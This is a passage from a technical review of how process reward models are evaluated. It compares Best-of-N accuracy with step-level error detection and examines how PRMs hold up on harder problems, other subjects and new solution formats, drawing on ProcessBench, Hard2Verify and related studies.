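AUC is useful for checking whether a shift has damaged the PRM's ranking or only its score level. It can't show whether a step scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct. Testing that calibration requires measures such as the Brier score.

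AUC can also mislead when the tester pools steps from different problems. For example, a PRM might give 0.9 to every step of an easy problem and 0.6 to every step of a hard one. If 10% of the steps are wrong in the easy problems and 40% in the hard ones, with equal numbers of steps from each, the AUC is 0.70. But the PRM gives correct and wrong steps in the same problem identical scores, so comparing only pairs from the same problem gives an AUC of 0.5.

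### Does Best-of-N accuracy measure step verification?

Because step labels are expensive, many developers test PRMs by Best-of-N accuracy, which needs only an answer key. It is the share of problems where the solution the PRM picks has the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N accuracy is a poor substitute for step-level metrics. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and selected the highest-scoring one. Accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 69.3% across eleven PRMs, while their average ProcessBench F1 ranged from 26.6 to 78.3. One reason for the narrow spread in accuracy is that a PRM can affect the result only when the eight solutions include both right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, for example, majority voting was already right on 96.7% of problems, and a perfect choice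 among the eight would have reached 98.1%.

Another reason is that Best-of-N gives full credit to right answers reached by flawed steps, which are common on olympiad problems. An accurate PRM should score these solutions low. If they are the only ones among the eight with the right answer, an accurate PRM may do worse on the problem than one that misses the flawed steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but at least one wrong step:

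| Training labels | Errors caught in right-answer solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen's Monte Carlo labels | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen's judge labels | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| PRM800K's human labels | 38.2% | 64.9% |

They describe the two trends as opposite. That's true of the last three rows, but the Best-of-8 scores there differ by only one point in total, which could easily be noise. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels also came last on both measures. It's safer to conclude that Best-of-8 scores barely change even when the ability to catch these errors differs tenfold.

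The comparison with an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, is more convincing. The ORM reached 68.9% in Best-of-8, just behind the best PRM's 69.3%. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench by having it score each partial solution separately, its F1 was 38.9, against 78.3 for that PRM. The two models were almost equally good at choosing answers, even though the PRM was much better at finding errors.

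Zhang and colleagues also checked which step received each PRM's lowest score in the solutions it selected. The lowest score has the most influence on the choice when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. For four of the eleven PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of selected solutions. EurusPRM-Stage1 had the highest share, at 54.6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that tuning PRMs for Best-of-N has made them more like ORMs.

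This may be right for some of them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. EurusPRM's developers derived its step scores from an ORM, so its focus on the answer could come from the training method. The two PRMs with the lowest shares, at 9.1% and 9.8%, scored only 28.4 and 28.9 on ProcessBench, so a low share isn't a sign of careful checking either. And if the scores estimate the chance of success, a solution with a wrong answer should score lowest at its last step.

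Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between PRMBench scores and Best-of-8 accuracy on solutions from QwQ, but this finding depends on similarly small differences in accuracy. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven PRMs (47.0) but the second-highest Best-of-8 accuracy (74.3%), only 0.9 points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest PRMBench score (65.5). In Zhang and colleagues' results, the two PRMs that were best at finding errors were also the best at choosing answers.

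### When Best-of-N is the right test

Many users never read the steps. Someone who runs a model eight times to get the right number cares how often the PRM picks it, which is what Best-of-N measures. They can run this test on solutions from the generator they intend to use, and repeat it on any new set of problems with known answers. They can't learn from ProcessBench whether a PRM is worth running at all. Gadetsky and colleagues showed that their PRM beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points with 256 solutions per problem from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a practical comparison that step-level scores don't provide.

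Best-of-N accuracy means little without two reference points, however. One is majority voting and the other is pass@N, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N. The share of the available gain that a PRM captures is

$$\frac{\text{Best-of-}N - \text{majority}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{majority}}.$$

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting scored 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.6%, closing 16% of that gap, and the 72B version closed 36%. The other nine PRMs did worse than majority voting. In the QwQ test, however, majority voting scored only 56.1%, and all seven PRMs beat it by at least 16 points. Whether a PRM beats voting depends heavily on the generator, so a result for one generator may not hold for another.

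Best-of-N is the wrong test when the steps themselves matter, as in checking a proof, marking a student's work or rewarding a generator for sound reasoning. The answer checker from the invented set would be useless for these tasks, although it would get a perfect Best-of-N score.

### Does the PRM follow the steps or the answer?

A more direct test sorts solutions by whether the answer is right and whether the steps are sound, then compares how the PRM scores each group. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* to motivate a new training method, causal counterfactual policy optimization. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each problem from GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval, and checked the answers with a solver or by running code. Human raters, aided by arithmetic checkers and code execution, scored the validity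 of each solution's steps from 0 to 1.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound steps | Near ideal | Near miss |
| Flawed steps | Lucky guess | Fully bad |

They then scored the solutions with two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B, and with an ordinary reward for right answers. The scores correlated much more strongly with the final answer than with the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal solutions, and near misses scored almost as low as fully bad ones.

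The result for lucky guesses is the more informative one. It fits with Zhang and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K caught only 38.2% of the errors in solutions with correct answers, despite being trained on human labels.

The near misses are harder to interpret, because a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere. In Wang and colleagues' example, the task is to find the largest a for which a + b = 36 and a divides b. The near miss correctly derives a = 18 and then states the answer as 2. A PRM that scores this last line should give it a low score, and the whole solution should then score low too if the step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. Stricter labels leave almost no near misses. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, all 241 flawless solutions have the right answer.

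Their lucky guess raises a different difficulty. The solution sets a = b, gets 18 and confirms that 18 divides 18. These steps are true, but they don't show that 18 is the largest possible value. A PRM that judges each statement on its own could reasonably accept every step, while one that requires justification should not.

Comparing the two correlations isn't quite fair either. A program can check a final answer almost without error, but people's ratings of steps contain some noise, which lowers the correlation. The noise would exaggerate the difference between the correlations, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

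Comparing only solutions with the same final answer avoids most of these problems. Among solutions with the right answer, a PRM that evaluates the steps should score the sound ones higher, whereas an answer checker would score them all the same. Suppose nine of the 12 flawed solutions that the PRM accepted in the invented set had the right answer.

| Accepted by | Sound, right answer (40) | Flawed, right answer (20) | Flawed, wrong answer (40) |
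| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Answer checker | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Among solutions with right answers, the PRM accepts 80% of the sound ones and 45% of the flawed ones, a difference of 35 points. The answer checker accepts all of them. When the answer is wrong, the PRM accepts only 8% of flawed solutions. This lower rate suggests that its decisions depend partly on the final answer, unless errors are harder to spot in right-answer solutions. ProcessBench already has the labels for this test.

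## Do these models stay reliable on harder problems?

Expert step labels cost the most on hard problems, so developers would like to train a PRM on easy problems and use it on hard ones. Two studies from 2024 were encouraging, but neither measured how well a PRM judges individual steps, and tests that do measure this have been less encouraging.

### The case for optimism

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) split the MATH dataset by its difficulty ratings, which run from 1 to 5. They gave their models solutions and labels for the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The generators and reward models both started from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. One set of experiments used PRM800K's human labels, and another used Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

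The first test was weighted voting, which counts each solution as a vote for its answer, weighted by the reward model's score. On MATH-500, this consistently beat plain majority voting, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B models reached 52.5% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also used the PRM in reinforcement learning, where it was the only source of reward on the hard questions. These are the results for the 7B generator with Math-Shepherd's labels:

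| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy questions, with rewards for right answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all questions, with the PRM's scores as well | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The overall accuracy in the last row is 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% that Math-Shepherd reached with training data from every level. But most of the improvement is on easy problems. The test has about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 15.3% to 16.0% means two more correct answers. With another reinforcement learning method, direct preference optimisation, adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. The PRM may not be the cause, because accuracy also fell, to 12.2%, when the method also had the correct answers to the hard questions.

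Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models that answer questions rather than PRMs. They asked how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data, and measured it as the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are a model's accuracies on hard test questions with no training, after training on easy data and after training on hard data. If these are 50%, 58% and 60%, training on easy data gains 8 of the 10 points that training on hard data does, so it recovers 80% of the gap.

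The main experiments used Llama-2-70b on four question sets, ranging from primary-school science to university-level science and mathematics. Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but recovered less when the difference in difficulty was very wide. On university questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

They also tested label noise by mislabelling 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones. The easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions than the hard ones did. This partly supports *SCAN*'s decision to drop problems that the rollout model can't solve. However, they set the error rates by hand, whereas Monte Carlo errors follow a pattern that a PRM can learn.

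The supervision gap recovered compares a model with one trained on hard data, so a model can recover 100% of the gap and still do much worse on hard questions than on easy ones. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder on every measure of difficulty they tried. That drop matters when deciding whether to trust a PRM's verdicts on olympiad problems.

### ProcessBench scores from easy to hard

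ProcessBench's four parts directly test whether these models stay reliable on harder problems. The table shows F1 for finding the first error. Xie and colleagues trained the PRMs in the first three rows, and the other scores come from *SCAN*. Judging by their names, all eight PRMs build on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math. The last two columns compare the GSM8K part with the Omni-MATH part.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Points lost | Share kept |
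| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie, raw Monte Carlo | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 28.8 | 41% |
| Xie, repair check only | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 42% |
| Xie, repair check and relabelling | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 35.1 | 55% |
| Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 54.8 | 12% |
| SCAN-Base | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 27.3 | 63% |
| SCAN-Pro | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 55% |
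| PRM800K's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 23.9 | 65% |
| Qwen's consensus-filtered labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 16.1 | 80% |

Whether denoising made Xie and colleagues' PRM more robust depends on the measure. From GSM8K, the easiest part of the benchmark, to Omni-MATH, the hardest, the fully denoised PRM's F1 fell by 35.1 points and the raw one's by 28.8. But the denoised PRM kept 55% of its F1, while the raw one kept only 41%. Denoising raised F1 on both parts, but the drop in points grew because the gain was larger on GSM8K (29.2 points) than on Omni-MATH (22.9).

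Measuring robustness by points lost favours PRMs that start with low scores, while measuring it by the share of the score kept counts a fall from 10 to 5 the same as a fall from 80 to 40. Someone who wants to check olympiad solutions can ignore both measures and compare the scores directly, 42.8 against 19.9. For a claim about robustness, it's safest to report the scores on the easiest and hardest problems so that readers can calculate either measure.

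Some of the F1 scores in Xie and colleagues' table don't match the two accuracies they should be calculated from. The mismatch is at most 1.2 points for the raw PRM and 0.9 for the fully denoised one, but it reaches 4.1 for the PRM with only the repair check. When F1 is recalculated from the accuracies, the raw PRM loses 28.0 points and keeps 43% of its score, while the denoised PRM loses 34.6 points and keeps 55%. The denoised PRM therefore still loses more points but keeps a larger share of its score. Sampling error is a bigger worry. The GSM8K part has only 207 flawed solutions, so each drop is uncertain by roughly three or four points, and the difference in points lost could be due to chance.

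The Qwen PRM has the smallest drop on either measure, but it differs from the other models in more than its filter. Its training used 1.5 million solutions and a 72B judge, while Xie and colleagues used 128,000 solutions and a 7B judge. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the amount of data, and their method's F1 on GSM8K rose from 57.2 to 77.9 as they increased the data from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions.

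More data may help less on hard problems, though. SCAN-Pro has nearly twice as much training data as SCAN-Base, with labels from two additional rollout models. It scores 7.1 points higher than SCAN-Base on GSM8K, 3.6 higher on MATH and 0.7 higher on OlympiadBench, but 2.3 lower on Omni-MATH. The last two differences are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that the extra data helped with olympiad problems. *SCAN* also claims to have surpassed human labels, and SCAN-Pro does have a higher average F1 than the PRM trained on PRM800K, at 59.1 against 56.5. But that lead comes from the easier problems in GSM8K and MATH. The PRM trained on PRM800K is 4.8 points ahead on OlympiadBench and level on Omni-MATH.

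In the table, PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and PRMs trained on PRM800K's are less than six points apart on GSM8K but almost 37 points apart on Omni-MATH. A developer who tested only on grade-school problems would have concluded that Math-Shepherd's cheap labels were nearly as good as PRM800K's human ones.

Scores averaged over all four parts hide this sort of difference, which makes some newer results hard to interpret. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels steps without rollouts. It scores each step by how much the step raises a language model's log probability of the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. A step that doubles the probability of the right answer and does not change the probabilities of the wrong ones would score log 2, or about 0.69, before rescaling. The paper's efficiency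 figures imply that these labels gave a ProcessBench F1 about 25% higher than ordinary Monte Carlo labels on the same 80,000 solutions, and took 16% of the labelling time.

That is an impressive saving, but the advantage could come entirely from the easy parts. There is some reason to expect trouble on hard problems, because a correct early step will get little credit if the model can't distinguish the right answer from a wrong one until the last few lines. Lee and colleagues found that their labels were noisy on early steps, and their best method uses rollouts for the first step.

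### Missed errors and false alarms

F1 combines how often a PRM locates the first error in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a flawless one, and these two accuracies don't fall together. The table shows both for six of the PRMs.

| Training labels | GSM8K, flawed | Omni-MATH, flawed | GSM8K, flawless | Omni-MATH, flawless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie, raw Monte Carlo | 33.2% | 12.9% | 92.7% | 54.6% |
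| Xie, repair check and relabelling | 65.5% | 32.9% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo | 46.4% | 4.0% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| SCAN-Pro | 72.9% | 37.8% | 90.7% | 53.1% |
| PRM800K's human labels | 53.1% | 29.8% | 95.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen's consensus-filtered labels | 72.0% | 55.2% | 96.4% | 83.0% |

All six PRMs located fewer errors on Omni-MATH. Their false alarm rates varied much more. SCAN-Pro and both of Xie and colleagues' PRMs rejected between 38% and 47% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels rejected 14%. We would expect this if the first three had learned from false negative labels, which are concentrated on problems that the rollout model can't solve. When many correct steps in hard problems are labelled as errors, a PRM may learn to treat anything that looks difficult as an error.

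The repair check's results fit this explanation, since it can't fix the label of a correct step whose rollouts all failed. On Omni-MATH, the check raised the share of errors located from 12.9% to 20.8% but barely changed the share of flawless solutions accepted, which went from 54.6% to 55.7%. Relabelling then raised these shares to 32.9% and 61.9%. Relabelling also improved F1 more on Omni-MATH (14.3 points) than on GSM8K (10.3 points). That is surprisingly good for a method that can't correct systematic errors, so perhaps many of the bad labels on hard training problems were scattered.

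The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels failed in the opposite way. It accepted 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but missed nearly all of the errors. Different thresholds or rollout models could account for some of the contrast. Monte Carlo labels evidently don't always lead to the same kind of mistake on hard problems, so a tester has to check accuracy both on flawless solutions and on those with errors.

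### Choosing answers on hard problems

A PRM can get worse at finding errors and more useful for choosing answers at the same time. *SCAN* tested Best-of-8 with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 96.9% | 87.3% | 43.0% |
| SCAN-Pro | 97.1% | 87.3% | 47.7% |
| At least one right answer among the eight | 98.0% | 92.0% | 60.4% |

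SCAN-Pro added 0.2 points to majority voting on GSM8K and 4.7 on OlympiadBench, even though it was much worse at finding errors in the OlympiadBench problems. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 80.9 for the GSM8K part and 45.9 for the OlympiadBench part. On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong even when a right one is available, so even an unreliable PRM has more chances to help. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues saw the largest benefit on levels 4 and 5, a result that doesn't conflict with the ProcessBench scores.

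Denoised PRMs don't always beat majority voting on harder problems. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, Xie and colleagues used their denoised PRM to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its choices were right 52.7% of the time, slightly less often than majority voting at 53.3%.

### Hard2Verify: recent proofs by strong models

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify in 2025. The table shows balanced F1 for some of them, with average ProcessBench scores where available.

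| Model | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Prompted judges* | | | |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| *PRMs* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
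| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | – | 28.7 | 22.4 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 74.3 | 26.0 | 60.3 |

Qwen's 7B PRM kept 80% of its F1 from the GSM8K part of ProcessBench to the Omni-MATH part, but its F1 then fell by about half, from 66.3 on Omni-MATH to 32.5 on Hard2Verify. UniversalPRM-7B fell from 66.4 to 26.0 between the same two test sets. So a PRM can perform fairly well on olympiad problems that mostly have a short final answer and still do badly on recent proofs.

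Hard2Verify describes the Qwen PRMs as performing far below random guessing at finding the first error, but its baseline is wrong. It assumes that a guesser would be right on half of the flawed solutions and half of the flawless ones. Guessing would locate the first error much less often than that, because the benchmark's solutions have about nine steps each. A guesser that reports "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would be right on 50% of the flawless solutions and about 6% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 10. The Qwen PRMs score well above that, though they are still too unreliable for checking proofs.

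The best prompted judges did much better, but their scores depended heavily on how they were used. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every step and taking the first one it rejected raised its first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8. The same method raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's every-step score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several short attempts made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what a current judge can do.

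### What explains the drop?

Part of it could come from the test, because ProcessBench's parts differ in more than the difficulty of their problems. The share of flawed solutions rises, but ProcessBench F1 doesn't depend on it. Two other differences are easy to check:

- Solutions get longer, from 5.3 steps to 8.6 on average among the flawed ones, which gives a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm. At a constant rate per step, the extra length would lower the denoised PRM's accuracy on flawless solutions from 95.1% to about 92%. It actually fell to 61.9%.
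- Flawed solutions with a right answer, which are harder to catch, rise from 3% of the flawed solutions to 34%. Even if the denoised PRM located none of the errors in them, this change would take its accuracy on flawed solutions from 65.5% to about 45%. It fell to 32.9%.

Flawed solutions that reach a right answer could explain more of the drop in the Qwen PRM's accuracy. In the same worst case, its accuracy on flawed solutions would fall from 72.0% to 49%, but it actually fell only to 55.2%. Flawed solutions with a right answer could therefore account for all of the errors that the PRM newly missed, although they probably don't.

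The change of generators is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop, because the olympiad parts use stronger generators, which may make subtler mistakes. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two stronger generators. A test would have to vary the problems and the generators separately to show how much of the drop comes from each.

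Noisy labels can't explain the whole decline, because models that weren't trained on weak step labels also get worse. The PRM trained on human labels lost 35% of its F1 from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. Among prompted judges, GPT-4o lost 32%, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 31% and QwQ-32B-Preview 30%, although Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost 48%. A loss of about a third therefore seems normal on this benchmark even without weak labels. The PRMs trained on raw Monte Carlo labels lost 59% and 88%, and label noise is the most likely reason for the additional loss, especially given the false alarms.

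As problems got harder, the Qwen PRM kept more of its score than any of these judges did, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had labelled its training data. It beat that judge by 6 points on GSM8K and by 14 on Omni-MATH. So a PRM can be more accurate on hard problems than the judge that labelled its data. Requiring the rollouts to agree with the judge may have removed many of the judge's mistakes, or training on so many examples may have averaged them out.

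The remaining explanation is that the underlying model can't check solutions to hard problems because it can't solve them. Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest judges accepted almost every step, and that the ranking of judges roughly followed their ability to solve difficult problems. They suggest that a model may need some minimum solving ability to verify solutions. This is plausible, particularly for proofs, where a verifier has to work out what is missing. But it can't explain the differences between the PRMs in the ProcessBench table. They all build on models of the same family and size, yet their Omni-MATH scores range from 7.7 to 66.3, so most of them score far below what a 7B model can achieve with better training.

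On Hard2Verify, Qwen's 72B PRM scored only 4.8 points higher than its 7B PRM at finding the first error. The best judges differ from both PRMs in solving ability, but they also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the PRMs score each step directly. The gains from longer reasoning suggest that writing it out matters a lot.

A comparison by Pandit and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that verifying tends to be easier than solving, which would be good news for weaker verifiers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own solutions, and on most problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a verifier that accepts every step would get the same figure for both. If 70% of the steps in a solution are right, it agrees with the annotators 70% of the time. A higher share shows only that the model does better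 than accepting everything.

*SCAN* took a more informative approach to labels and sorted problems by how often the rollout model solved them. Sorting the problems in a single part of ProcessBench by how often a PRM's base model solves them would show whether the PRM's mistakes are concentrated on problems the base model can't solve.

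## Do they transfer to other subjects, formats and longer solutions?

The tests on harder problems covered only mathematics. Lightman and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, beat the ORM on exams that included chemistry and physics, so a PRM trained on good labels can still work when the subject changes. However, much of that test was mathematics, and the PRM only had to choose between finished solutions. PRMs do much worse when they have to find errors in medicine or biology.

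### Finding errors in science, medicine and logic

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, tested mathematics PRMs on MR-Ben, a benchmark that covers several subjects. They scored how well the PRMs found the first wrong step, using the same F1 as ProcessBench. All four PRMs in the table build on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Two were trained to predict a numerical label (regression) and two to label steps as correct or wrong (classification), so the fair comparisons are within each pair.

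| Training labels | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Logic | Average outside mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K's human labels, regression | 47.5 | 40.0 | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, regression | 25.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| PRM800K's human labels, classification | 47.7 | 28.7 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
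| Qwen's consensus-filtered labels, classification | 55.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 28.2 |

In the regression pair, the PRM with human labels kept 58% of its mathematics score in the other subjects, and the one with Monte Carlo labels kept 18%. In the classification pair, the PRM with Qwen's filtered labels did at least as well as the one with human labels, keeping 51% against 45%. So raw Monte Carlo labels seem to make a PRM lose much more of its score when the subject changes, but weak labels don't necessarily have this effect. The training solutions also differ within each pair, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

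Even the PRMs trained on human labels lost around half their score. This may be partly because the underlying model specialises in mathematics and knows little medicine. When Pisano and Navigli trained the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K instead, it scored lower than the Qwen version in mathematics (39.3) but almost as well outside mathematics (25.9 against 27.6).

### Training on other subjects

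One remedy is to train on more subjects. VersaPRM (2025) was trained on 84,098 solutions to questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark with 14 categories, from law to engineering. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labelled the steps. *ContextPRM* (2025) compares VersaPRM with mathematics PRMs in nine categories far from mathematics, weighting each solution's vote by its PRM score. The mathematics PRMs gained only about 0.5 points over plain majority voting, and VersaPRM gained 2.2.

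*ContextPRM*'s own model gained 6.5 points. It was trained on the same solutions with new labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each step followed from the one before as well as whether it was correct. The model also scores each step from only the question, the previous step and the step itself. Outside mathematics, the new labels and the shorter input each improved on VersaPRM by about one point alone, and by 4.3 points together. In mathematics, the combination scored 2.2 points below VersaPRM.

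The relabelling also gives some idea of how uncertain step labels are outside mathematics. The old and new labels agreed on which step contained the first error, or that there was none, in only 56% of solutions. The two judges followed different criteria, so not every disagreement is a mistake.

*ContextPRM* attributes the improvement to learning logical flow that is common to all subjects, but one of its examples doesn't fit this explanation. In it, one step in a solution gives biotin as the vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids, when the right answer is riboflavin. VersaPRM scored this step 0.98 and the new model scored it 0.01. The step is factually wrong but contains no faulty inference, so the new model must have used some knowledge of biochemistry. The new model also reads only the previous step, which should make it hard to detect contradictions with much earlier steps.

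To test transfer more directly, *ContextPRM* trained a separate model on each category and tested each model on every category. The table gives the average gains over majority voting for five of these models. The numbers of training solutions come from *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used the same data.

| Training category | Training solutions | Average gain |
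| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 1,275 | 1.2 points |
| Physics | 6,680 | 1.7 points |
| Health | 7,202 | 2.9 points |
| Philosophy | 3,125 | 3.4 points |
| Psychology | 7,901 | 3.6 points |

*ContextPRM* suggests that philosophy and psychology depend more on logic, while history and physics depend more on knowledge. Calling psychology more logical than physics looks like an explanation found after the fact. History may have done poorly because it had so little data, but that can't explain why physics did worse than philosophy. *ContextPRM* also suggests, more convincingly, that physics solutions had less to add because the base model had already been trained on PRM800K. That earlier training also means that none of these models learned from a single subject alone.

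Pisano and Navigli tried a different remedy, adding planning puzzles to the training data. In these puzzles, each step is an action such as moving a block or pushing a box, and a program that finds the shortest solution can label it exactly. An impossible action gets 0, one that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, one that has to be undone gets 0.5, a valid but inefficient one gets 0.75, and an optimal one gets 1. With about a million of these steps added, average F1 outside mathematics rose from 27.6 to 33.5 for the regression PRM with human labels and from 4.6 to 18.4 for the one with Monte Carlo labels.

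They suggest that learning to check whether an action's conditions hold carries over to checking ordinary reasoning. That may be true, but comparing training with and without the extra data doesn't show whether planning matters or whether any large supply of exact labels would have helped as much.

They also held out one type of puzzle, called Rooms. Without planning data, Qwen's PRM accepted every flawless Rooms solution but located only 9.5% of the errors. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels accepted none of the flawless Rooms solutions, although it had accepted 96.7% of those in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. So a PRM that misses errors after one shift may raise constant false alarms after another. After training on the other puzzles, both PRMs located more than 80% of the errors in Rooms and accepted about 99% of the flawless solutions. However, the automatically generated text in Rooms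 follows the same kind of template as the training puzzles, so this result doesn't show that the PRMs transfer to a new format as well as a new subject.

### A change of format

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tried to test whether their reward models transfer to a new format. They trained the models on solutions divided into labelled actions such as "assess", "advance" and "verify". They treated Best-of-N on new solutions in this style as in-distribution, and ProcessBench, whose solutions are ordinary paragraphs, as a format shift.

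The models are implicit PRMs, which need no step labels. Training adjusts a language model until it gives correct solutions a higher probability than a reference copy does, and wrong solutions a lower one. The score of step t is then

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in s_t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the step, π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference copy, and β is a constant. (This can be turned into a probability with a logistic function.)

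Ordinary implicit PRMs fit only the total score over the whole solution. Step scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 have the same total as 3, −2 and 1, so both sets fit the training data equally well, even though the second would mark the middle step as wrong. Gao and colleagues' version, IPVRM, also uses only the final outcome but fits the average after every token, which restricts how the model can divide the total among steps.

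| Base model | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 25.1% | 28.1% | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.7% | 46.8% | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4% | 8.6% | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3% | 20.7% | 30.0 | 38.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the older method depends on the training format and that theirs transfers better. But the task also changes, from ranking whole solutions to locating errors. A model that never learned to divide its total among steps would probably be bad at locating errors even in its training format.

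Another of their experiments suggests that the task matters. With Qwen3-0.6B-Base, giving more weight to early tokens in training improved ProcessBench F1 but lowered Best-of-N accuracy, and giving more weight to late tokens did the reverse. They also scored ProcessBench steps with the formula above rather than the running average that IPVRM learns, because this raised F1 for all the implicit models. IPVRM does seem better at finding errors, at least with small base models. It is still unknown how much a change of format alone hurts any of these models.

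### Four kinds of reward model in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues made the broadest comparison outside mathematics, and their results challenge the assumption that PRMs are better than ORMs. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same base models. Two were discriminative, an ORM and a PRM whose lowest step score counts as the solution score. The other two were generative:

- A generative ORM writes a critique and then answers Yes or No to whether the answer is correct.
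- A generative PRM writes a critique and gives a verdict on each step, stopping at the first error, before it judges the whole solution.

Each generative model produces several critiques per solution, and its score is the average probability of Yes.

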